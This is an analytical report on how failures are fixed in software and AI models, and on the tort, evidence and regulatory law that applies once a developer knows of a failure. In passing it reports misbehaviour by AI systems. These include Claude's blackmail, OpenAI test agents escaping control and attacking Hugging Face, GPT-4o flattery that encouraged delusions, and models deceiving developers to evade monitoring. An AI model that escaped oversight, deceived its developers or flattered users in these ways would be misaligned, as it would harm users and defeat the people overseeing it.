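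These counts show that attackers benefit from incomplete patches. We can't use them to estimate what share of patches fail, because Project Zero started from successful attacks and didn't count the patches that worked.

*P2PATCH* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) started with 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs. For each one, an AI agent built a working attack and a second agent wrote a patch that blocked it. The first agent then tried to exploit the same vulnerability in the patched program, and succeeded in 41 of the 101 runs. A test that used only the original attack would have accepted those 41 patches.

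Another repair didn't reliably end the problem. After the second agent blocked the new attack, the first agent found another in 37% of the runs that got that far. The rates in the next two rounds were 53% and 50%, though those rounds included only 15 and 8 runs. In four runs, the first agent was still finding new attacks at the four-round limit.

AI agents wrote all of these patches and an automated check accepted them, so the 41% does not measure how often patches approved by software maintainers fail. The main runs used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model well behind the best now available. Iranmanesh and colleagues treat 41% as an upper limit on truly different attacks, because their system rejected exact repeats but could not tell whether a new attack was the old one in another form.

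The researchers also found attacks that still worked after the official, human-written fix for 40 of the 101 vulnerabilities. The projects later closed 14 of these gaps, in one case nine and a half years after the original fix. For example, a 2016 patch to plexus-utils, a library used by many Java projects, was meant to stop a malicious archive from writing files outside its own folder. The patch compared folder names only by their opening characters, so it could mistake a neighbouring folder for the permitted one. The engineers had understood the flaw and put the check in the right place, but made it slightly too loose.

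Using each successful attack as a permanent test made the patches better. They blocked an average of 84.7% of attacks that the agents had never seen and that the official fixes stop, up from 78.1% with a single attempt at a patch. On attacks that the official fixes miss, the average rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. The average cost per vulnerability rose from $0.45 to $2.09, which is still very little for a security repair.

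A patch can also stop every attack by breaking the program. *DEEPDIFF* (Sarker and Lahiri, 2026) describes a faulty patch for OpenSC, smart card software that crashed when it received certain invalid names. The patch rejected every name the program could read, including valid ones. The crash disappeared and the program passed its developers' tests, but it could no longer create the files the names were for.

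Sarker and Lahiri's method runs the original program and the patched one on harmless inputs and looks for differences. They built a collection of 630 candidate patches for 118 vulnerabilities and tested the method on 385 of the patches, including 251 that had changed the program's behaviour. Detection of these patches rose from 6% to 64%. A version that had an AI model read the code to look for differences found 79%, but it can also report differences that aren't real.

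Some differences are intentional. The OpenSC developers, for instance, correctly changed how their program handled an error that hadn't caused a crash, and the method flags that patch too. So someone who knows what the program is for still has to decide whether a change does damage.

### What carries over to AI models

Finding the cause is harder in a model than in plexus-utils, where one loose check was to blame. Developers can sometimes find a cause in the training, as Anthropic did when it traced Claude's blackmail mainly to a gap in the safety data. But such explanations are often uncertain, and people may need protection before anyone has one. It would therefore be a mistake to forbid any fix until the developer has proved the cause. But the Waymo case shows that a plausible cause isn't enough. Under a better rule, the developer would write down its best explanation, predict which other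 questions the model will fail if that explanation is right, and test the model on them.

An attack on ordinary software usually either works or doesn't, so engineers can replay it once after a patch. A model's answers vary randomly, so its regression tests have to measure failure rates over many runs. DeepDiff's comparison needs the same adjustment. The developer has to compare how often the answers are correct and useful, and their exact wording matters much less because two answers from an unchanged model can differ.

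When an attack failed because the program wouldn't build or the test timed out, P2Patch scored the result as inconclusive and gave the patch no credit. Tests of AI models need an inconclusive category too. For example, counting Grok's error messages in the Reuters tests as refusals would have made its safeguards look better than they were.

A filter on a chatbot is a correction in the medical device sense, because the model behind it can still give the dangerous advice. The filter can still be useful, just as a saw guard is useful even though the blade stays sharp. But the filter in the earlier example still let through 200 bad answers a week, so the developer should keep the case open after installing it, until the retrained model has passed its tests or the developer has decided, with reasons, that the filter is enough.

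The developer should also name a person responsible for handling the failure until the case is closed. At Waymo, a safety committee decided to install the school bus correction outside the normal release schedule, and a separate safety board decided on the recall. At OpenAI, such a person could have linked the agents' message board to the crash in July. Naming someone takes little effort and doesn't require understanding how the model works.

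The effectiveness check carries over to AI if it uses the right numbers, and NHTSA's request to Tesla is a good template. For the weeks before and after the fix, the chatbot's developer would report how many questions about missed doses the chatbot answered each week, how many of the answers were dangerous, and how many good answers the filter blocked. The developer would separately report the share of customers who have the update.

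Searching for variants also carries over, and is probably even more useful for models than for ordinary software, because people can phrase the same request in so many ways. The developer should have someone attack the repaired model and add each successful attempt to the permanent tests. But no search will find every variant, so a requirement of zero failures doesn't carry over. NHTSA is willing to close cases when incidents are rare and minor, which is a more realistic standard, provided the limit is much stricter for failures that can kill.

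The power to reopen a case would need the most adaptation for AI. A car recall covers a list of vehicles, but a developer can replace a model within months, and the failure may return in a successor that the original case didn't cover. An inquiry into an AI fix would therefore have to follow the failure from one model to the next. It would also need a clear question and the right to obtain data, as NHTSA's queries have.

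## How courts treat a developer that already knew

People harmed by a chatbot can start a similar inquiry by suing. A US court can order the developer to hand over its test results, internal messages and the complaints it received, and a jury can then decide whether the developer did enough with what it knew. In the main lawsuits against AI developers, judges have so far ruled only on preliminary questions. Tort law, the general law of injuries, is the best guide to how these cases may end.

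### Reasonable care before and after a complaint

Suppose a patient named Ruth asks the chatbot in March about a missed blood-pressure tablet, takes the double dose it recommends, faints and breaks her hip. She complains, and within two days the developer installs a filter that blocks her question. In May another patient, Marta, asks the same question in Portuguese, follows the same advice and is hurt too, and both women sue.

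A plaintiff's simplest claim is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan considers it the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. California tells jurors to ask how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation, which includes what the defendant knew.

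Ruth has to show that the developer should have foreseen harm of this general kind, even if it couldn't have foreseen the exact question. That means showing that it should have expected dangerous advice about doses, perhaps because its own tests had found similar errors. The developer can reply that it tested medical advice carefully and that no test finds everything. That reply is much weaker against Marta, who can point to Ruth's complaint.

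In 1947 the US judge Learned Hand assessed reasonable care by comparing the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. Before March, finding such errors might have meant spending $5 million to check advice about thousands of medicines, to avoid an expected loss of $1 million. After Ruth's complaint, the developer could have tested its filter in 20 languages for $50,000. If skipping that test left a 30% chance of a $1 million injury, the expected loss was $300,000, six times the cost of the test.

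Juries rarely do this arithmetic, but it shows why a complaint matters so much. The complaint raises the developer's estimate of the probability of harm and makes the precaution less burdensome, because the developer now knows where to look.

Each woman must also prove that the missing precaution would have prevented her injury. This can be hard when nobody can trace how a model produced an answer. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. In a 1998 case about a drug overdose, a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happened, a jury may infer that the act caused it. Marta may not need this inference, because her lawyers can put her question to the March version of the filter and show that one test in Portuguese would have revealed the gap.

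Ramakrishnan would make the first step easier for people like Ruth. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by violating an obvious safety expectation, he would let the jury find negligence from the malfunction alone. The developer could still persuade the jury that it had been careful.

### Defects, warnings and recalls

Both women could also sue under product liability law, which covers defective goods. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, though it binds no court by itself. Under its rules, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unsafe. A product can also be defective because the seller gave no reasonable warning. California lets some plaintiffs win by showing the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer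 would expect.

A general notice that the chatbot makes mistakes might help the developer against Ruth. It would help less against Marta, because by May the developer knew about a specific dangerous answer and could have warned people who asked about missed doses.

Section 10 of the *Restatement* covers warnings after a sale. A seller must give one if a reasonable seller would, which depends on four conditions:

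- The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about the danger.
- It can reach them with a warning they can act on.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The developer of a hosted chatbot will often meet all four. It can search its records for conversations about missed doses and message those users. The message matters most for a patient who got the bad advice in February and is saving it for the next time she misses a tablet, because a filter or retraining won't correct the advice she already has. A company that has published its model's weights can usually warn only the businesses it knows are using them.

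Section 11 is much narrower. It makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered a recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and handled it carelessly. California goes further and lets a jury find a manufacturer negligent if a reasonable one would have recalled or repaired the product. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a diet drug case that Ramakrishnan cites, Pennsylvania's highest court described a range of duties, from giving a warning to giving a stronger one to taking the product off the market.

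It is unclear how well these rules for sold goods fit a chatbot. The developer still runs the model when Marta asks her question in May, so a court could treat the answer she gets as newly supplied and ask only whether the developer was careless in supplying it. That reading seems more natural, and it would make the limits in section 11 largely irrelevant to hosted models.

### What the jury hears about the earlier fix

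Marta will want to tell the jury about Ruth. Courts admit evidence of an earlier incident if it was substantially similar, and how similar it has to be depends on what the plaintiff wants to prove. To prove that the chatbot was defective, Marta needs a close match, and the developer can object that the language and the model version had changed. To prove notice, she needs only an incident that should have alerted the developer to the danger. What the jury hears could therefore depend on the distinction between a single bad output and a failure mode.

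The plaintiff will also want to mention the filter the developer added after her injury. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, she can't use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule exists so that companies don't put off repairs for fear that a jury will treat the repair as an admission of fault. A judge may still admit the measure for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or, if the developer denies that a precaution was feasible, proving that it was.

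Rule 407 protects only measures taken after the injury in the case. The developer installed its filter after Ruth's accident, so she can't use the filter to prove fault. But the developer installed it two months before Marta's accident, so the rule doesn't stop Marta from using it to show what the developer knew and how little the developer did.

Several federal courts have held that Rule 407 covers the repair but not the investigation that led to it, so an internal report on why the chatbot gave the advice may be admissible even in Ruth's case. State courts have their own rules. California's rule is similar for negligence claims, but in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) the state's supreme court held that it doesn't apply to strict liability claims, in which a plaintiff has to prove a defect but not carelessness.

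Punitive damages go beyond compensation and punish especially bad conduct. In California the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. Releasing a hurried filter that misses Portuguese is careless at worst. But if a manager had seen test results showing this failure and announced a complete fix anyway, Marta would have a serious claim to punitive damages.

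For punitive damages, California also requires that an officer, director or managing agent of the company took part in the misconduct, approved it or knowingly disregarded the danger. This protects companies from punishment for the acts of one junior employee, but it also gives them a reason to keep bad news from senior people. OpenAI's leaders handled the July crash without knowing about the message board that a team had seen in May. Such ignorance among leaders can help a company avoid punitive damages, even though it makes a recurrence more likely.

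| Issue | Ruth, hurt in March | Marta, hurt in May |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability | Must show that the developer should have expected such errors | Has Ruth's complaint as proof of notice |
| Warning earlier users | No duty unless the developer should already have known | The developer had two months in which to warn |
| The March filter | Can't use it to prove negligence | Can use it, because it came before her injury |
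| A wider filter installed in June | Can't use it to prove negligence | Can't use it to prove negligence |
| Punitive damages | Very unlikely | Possible if managers knew that variants still worked |

### What judges have decided about chatbots

The first major ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a Florida mother alleged that her son's conversations on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, had led to his suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go forward. According to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the company argued that its chatbot was a service and that the First Amendment protected users' right to receive its output. The judge treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned particular design features. She let the company raise its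 users' free speech rights but was not yet prepared to hold that the output was protected speech.

The focus on design features matters because courts have been reluctant to treat information as a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. A developer could compare its chatbot's advice on tablets to that book. Ruth and Marta would do better to sue over the missing safeguards than over what the chatbot said.

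The *Garcia* judge assumed that the allegations were true, as judges do when ruling on a request to dismiss, so she did not find that the chatbot was defective or had caused the death. No trial will decide those questions, because Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle the case and four related ones.

The largest group of cases against OpenAI is in California. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a San Francisco Superior Court order of 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy brought together 12 lawsuits from several counties. OpenAI supported the move, but it was opposed by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, and by First County Bank, which is suing over the killing of a woman by her son. Murphy decided only that a single judge should manage the cases.

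Joint management could still help the plaintiffs prove what OpenAI knew. They plan to collect documents jointly, and they say the original eight cases involve the same version of ChatGPT. A message about flattery found for one family's case could then be evidence of notice in another's, if the dates fit.

Raine died on 11 April 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update that it later rolled back, so his parents need evidence that OpenAI had notice earlier. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself on 5 August 2025, three months after OpenAI had publicly explained what went wrong with that update. The rollback came before the Soelberg deaths, so the rules against evidence of later repairs would not keep it from the jury.

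Soelberg's estate is suing OpenAI in federal court over his suicide, and First County Bank is suing it in state court over his mother's death. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the estate's case or wait for the state court, but he refused on 13 April 2026 (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). One of his reasons was that a duty to warn depends on the specific risks a defendant knew about, and OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and about violence towards others.

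That reasoning could limit what a general warning proves. In its spring 2025 posts, OpenAI acknowledged that a flattering model could feed anger and encourage impulsive acts, but it did not describe a user killing a relative. The plaintiffs will argue that the violence was a foreseeable result of the model's known behavior, while OpenAI can argue that it was a different risk from the one it had acknowledged.

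The two courts could also differ on whether to admit OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o as evidence. OpenAI withdrew the model in February 2026, after both deaths. In federal court, Rule 407 would normally prevent the estate from using the withdrawal to prove a defect. In state court, the *Ault* decision might let First County Bank use it for its strict liability claim.

KQED's November 2026 report *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* describes families who are still finding out whether the law can hold the company responsible.

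### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI has denied that it was careless. In its answer to the Raine family, which Ramakrishnan quotes, it said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also said Adam had an existing mental illness, which bears on whether ChatGPT caused his death. Careful testing is a proper defence to negligence, but its strength depends on what the tests measured. The April 2025 update also passed OpenAI's checks, but none of them measured flattery.

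Ramakrishnan found no case of an AI developer arguing in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He thinks that argument would hurt the developer, because a company that releases a model while admitting it can't control the danger risks punitive damages. A California law he cites also bars defendants from blaming harm on an AI system's autonomy.

One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting.

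This defence has good support in tort law, which usually does not require one person to protect another from a stranger's crime. One exception comes from *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Whether a chatbot company has any comparable duty is an open question, and the answer may depend on how specific the warnings were.

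Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed in San Francisco on 9 April, alleges that OpenAI had very specific warnings about a user. Doe says her former boyfriend used GPT-4o for months while it encouraged his delusions and wrote fake psychological reports about her, which he used to harass her. In August 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" and shut his account. Doe alleges that an employee reviewed the account the next day, decided closing it had been a mistake and restored it, although it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion".

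Doe reported him to OpenAI in November. She says the company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", promised appropriate action and then did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies.

One of Doe's claims is negligent entrustment, which applies when someone supplies a dangerous thing to a person they know is likely to misuse it. This claim concerns what OpenAI knew about the user as well as the model. Even if OpenAI had fixed GPT-4o's flattery, it would still have had to decide whether this man should keep his account. Doe wants the court to make OpenAI act on abuse reports and warn people when its records show they are targets.

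These are allegations, and Doe has not seen most of the evidence. She has no direct access to the man's chat logs, and relies on what he sent her, emails he copied her on, and his descriptions of the conversations. The employee may have had reasons for restoring the account that look better in context. Automated flags also catch harmless people, so someone has to be able to reverse them. But OpenAI can't easily say it had no warning if it received Doe's report and replied as she describes. The most important evidence is what the employee read in August and what anyone did with the report in November.

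### The suits by ten states

State attorneys general don't have to prove that a failure injured a particular person, and most of their claims concern deception. If OpenAI knew about a failure while telling the public that its product was safe, its statements may have been misleading even to users who weren't harmed.

Florida sued first, filing *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) on 1 June and naming Altman personally as a defendant. The Florida Attorney General accuses him and OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits on 14 October.

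Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compared the October complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight states allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, while ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide. The states also argue that whistleblowers had made the company aware of the dangers. Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

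The states share the same lawyers, and large parts of the complaints are identical, so the eight suits are not eight independent investigations that reached the same conclusion. But nine state courts, including Florida's, could now answer many of the same questions differently, and a fix that satisfies one court may not satisfy another.

The California Attorney General's suit of 16 November, *The People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*, concerns OpenAI's test agents. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the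 incidents.

A company that understood the warning signs and carried on may have consciously disregarded a danger, while one that missed them may only have been careless. By OpenAI's own account, some employees had seen agents escape in May, and on-call staff let the tests continue in June. This supports the claim that OpenAI had notice, but it doesn't establish what senior leaders knew.

The figure of 80 is harder to interpret. It could include agents that briefly reached a forbidden website as well as serious break-ins. The complaint's opening summary doesn't give the total number of tests or the number of incidents before July, which are the only ones that could have warned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. A dated list would settle much of this, but California says OpenAI has refused to provide one.

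OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened. The comparison with other labs has limited legal value. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios. Common practice is evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive because a whole industry can be careless.

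California is suing under its law against unfair business practices and for public nuisance, not for product liability. Public nuisance covers unreasonable interference with rights that the whole public shares. Ramakrishnan points out that product liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes, so it leaves out a model that escapes from an internal test. He prefers negligence for such cases because it applies to any careless conduct.

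California wants a court order that changes OpenAI's practices, and it wants OpenAI to give up profits from the risky ones. It also asks the court to restore money that people and organisations lost, and to impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each responsible defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The penalty per defendant would be $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, but $2.5 billion if each of a million Californians who received a misleading safety statement counted as one.

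The order could matter more than the damages, which make the company pay for a past failure but leave it to decide what to change. A judge who orders a change has to describe it precisely enough that everyone can tell whether OpenAI has complied. For example, the order could require OpenAI to let an outside expert try to break out of a repaired test environment before the tests resume.

### Whether lawsuits discourage companies from looking

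A plaintiff can later use any record of a failure to help prove that the developer had notice of it. Ramakrishnan worries that this gives developers a reason not to investigate risks, and not to record or disclose what they find. Companies already face market pressure not to publicise faults, and the prospect of a lawsuit adds to it. A test showing that a model can cause a kind of harm can also be evidence that the company knew, which makes punitive damages possible.

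An invented example shows when this incentive is strong. Suppose a developer that doesn't look for failures causes 100 injuries a year, each costing it $1 million in damages. Looking for them will prevent some injuries, but the developer's records will raise the cost of each remaining one to $3 million. If the search prevents 80 injuries, the total cost falls from $100 million to $60 million. If it prevents only 50, the cost rises to $150 million, even though 50 fewer people are hurt. The search saves the company money only if it prevents more than two thirds of the injuries.

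Negligence covers what a company should have known, so a developer that avoids looking for failures can still be liable. Records can also help the defendant, as OpenAI's reliance on its testing in the Raine case shows. If Marta's developer had tested its filter in 20 languages and missed only an unusual phrase, its records would be the best evidence that it had been careful.

OpenAI published a detailed account of its agents' behaviour in August, and the states that sued in October cite its admissions. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less. But xAI published no comparable account of Grok's images, and Virginia and Oregon sued it anyway. Neither case shows what the companies would have written down if they had not feared lawsuits. Ramakrishnan's argument is based on reasoning about incentives and on experience with other dangerous products, such as toxic chemicals, rather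 than on measurements of AI companies.

Some scholars want AI developers to be strictly liable for certain harms, however careful they had been. Plaintiffs would then have less need to prove what a company knew. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would solve the problem, because juries would still award more to the victims of a company that behaved badly, and any evidence that a model can cause harm would become more expensive for a company to hold. He also thinks strict liability could weaken a company's incentive to be careful when a disaster would bankrupt it. If a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets must choose between two options with the same chance of disaster, one causing $1 trillion in damage and the other $5 trillion, strict liability costs it the same amount either way. Under negligence, choosing the safer option can improve its chance of escaping liability.

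Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures make it more expensive for developers to stay silent. A developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not looked for the harm and disclosed it, or had not hired independent experts to investigate such risks. For catastrophic harm, it could also owe extra damages if it left out a precaution that a comparable developer used. This would give companies a strong reason to learn from failures their competitors had already fixed. But he doubts that any change to liability can fully remove the bad incentive, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate risks in advance and let independent parties check that they do.

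Lawmakers could also protect some safety records from use in court. US law already bars plaintiffs from using the NTSB's accident reports in suits for damages, though they can still gather evidence about the facts. A similar rule could protect the analysis that an AI developer shares with a safety agency, while leaving the original complaints and test results available so that Marta could still learn about Ruth.

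### Missing updates under the new EU directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product even if people use it over the internet, which avoids the American argument over services. A person can claim for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data. The claimant has to prove a defect and that it caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness.

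Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe, as long as that cause was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer that can supply updates counts as having control. If the chatbot was safe at launch but became dangerous when the recommended treatment for a disease changed, the developer could be liable for failing to update it.

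The directive does not itself require companies to issue updates, and a product isn't defective merely because a better version comes out later. But a court may consider a manufacturer's recall or other safety measure in deciding whether the product was defective. This differs from Rule 407, under which Ruth couldn't use the March filter to prove a defect. The EU rule gives courts more complete information, but it could make a company more hesitant to take such measures.

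Under the rules on evidence, a company gains less by staying silent. If a claimant makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. The company can rebut these presumptions, but it will usually need good records to do so.

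Bad advice may still be a difficult case. In 2021 the EU's top court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a painful reaction. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble likewise says that information is not a product. A chatbot developer might rely on that reasoning. The patient's best reply is that a newspaper only carries advice someone has written, whereas a chatbot produces its answers itself, so dangerous answers are a fault in how it works.

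A developer is not responsible for a missing update if installing the update was outside its control, for example because the product's owner ignored it. That could protect a company that published corrected weights and told its customers about them. The patient at the clinic that never installed the correction might have to sue the clinic instead.

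## What AI laws require once a failure is known

People usually can't sue over a failure until it has hurt someone. Three US states and the European Union have passed laws on the most advanced AI models, and these laws can apply earlier. They require developers to plan for severe risks, publish those plans and report serious incidents. None of them sets a fixed deadline for repairing a known failure.

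### Three state laws with the same core

*California SB 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds and take effect on 1 January 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws apply to any such developer with users in these states. Only a handful of models pass the computing threshold today, but the firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

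Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which all three laws define in the same way. It can be any of four things:

- Someone steals, changes or gets into a model's weights without permission, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

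A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or escaping control. Flattery, Grok's images and bad advice about tablets all fall outside this definition.

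The definition also excludes information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this type. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that rival models could find the same software flaws. That argument would not meet this exception, but showing that an ordinary security scanner could find them might.

The attack on Hugging Face probably falls outside the definition too. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". Nobody was hurt, and no public account puts the damage near $1 billion. The fourth kind of incident is the closest match, but a state would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI as well as escaping from it.

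| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining that it happened, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
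| Published safety framework | Required now | Required from January 2027 | Required from January 2028 |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from January 2028 |

In New York and Illinois, the reporting period begins when the developer has learned enough facts, so a company can't gain time by delaying a formal decision about what happened. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties over a failure to report, and only against large developers, although smaller frontier developers must also report incidents.

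The reports contain little that would help anyone judge a fix. Each state's form has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally, but it doesn't have to cover what the developer did in response. New York's law lets its new AI office consider adding "post-critical safety incident information" to the requirements. The reports are also exempt from public records laws. Each state will publish an anonymised summary every year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois, so outsiders won't be able to tell whether a company has reported the same failure twice.

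### When a published plan becomes a duty

These laws come closest to requiring a fix through the frontier AI framework, a document in which a large developer explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer applies safeguards, reviews whether they are adequate, uses outsiders to test them and responds to critical safety incidents. The developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework. Because the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer breaks its own rules, promises that used to be voluntary become enforceable.

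How much this matters depends on what the company promised. Suppose one developer's framework commits it to reproducing every reported universal jailbreak within five days and testing variants before it closes the case. If it takes nine days to reproduce one, it has broken the law. A developer whose framework says only that it responds rapidly to credible reports could take three months and argue that this was rapid for such a hard problem. The "rapid remediation" in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard has the same weakness.

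The laws therefore penalise developers more for making precise promises than vague ones. New York's law may reduce this problem a little, because it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. A developer can also weaken its framework without permission if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, but this would not excuse a promise it had already broken.

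A separate rule bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements to the public about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company could break this rule, even if nobody is hurt, by announcing a complete fix for a biological weapons jailbreak when its own tests show that variants still work.

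California and Illinois also protect employees who work on these risks and report a specific and substantial danger. A large developer must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns and update them every month on its investigation and any action taken. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter. These reports could help when leaders don't know what their staff have seen, as with the message board at OpenAI. But less than two months passed between the first sighting of the board and the attack on Hugging Face, so a quarterly report could easily have arrived too late.

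Illinois's audits will add an outside check on whether companies keep their promises. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, must be able to see unredacted documents, and has to describe any material departures from the requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. An auditor could establish that a company skipped the variant tests it had promised, but would have nothing to report on that point if the company never promised any.

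### The EU's continuing duty to reduce risk

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the US states' threshold. Article 55 requires the model's provider to test it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, and protect it from theft. The provider must also track serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

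A serious incident under the Act can involve a single person. The term covers death; serious harm to health, property, or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. Ruth's broken hip could qualify if her chatbot ran on a model in this group, although it would not count as a critical safety incident in California.

Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. The Code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines that run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. The deadlines are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident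 and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites the five-day and 15-day deadlines.

Reports under the Code must contain much more than the American ones. A company has to describe the chain of events, the root cause, any failure of its safeguards and what it has done in response. It must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The regulator can therefore follow a repair until it is finished, though the Code sets no deadline for finishing it.

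A failure can create duties under the Code even if it doesn't cause a serious incident. Before release, a signatory gives the AI Office a report on the model that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. If the signatory later has reasonable grounds to believe that this explanation no longer holds, it must reassess the risks and update the report. A near miss can provide those grounds. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, notes that signatories have also committed to introducing new safeguards when risks are no longer acceptable. So the EU rules can require a developer to fix a failure, but only if the failure is serious enough to change the developer's assessment of systemic risk.

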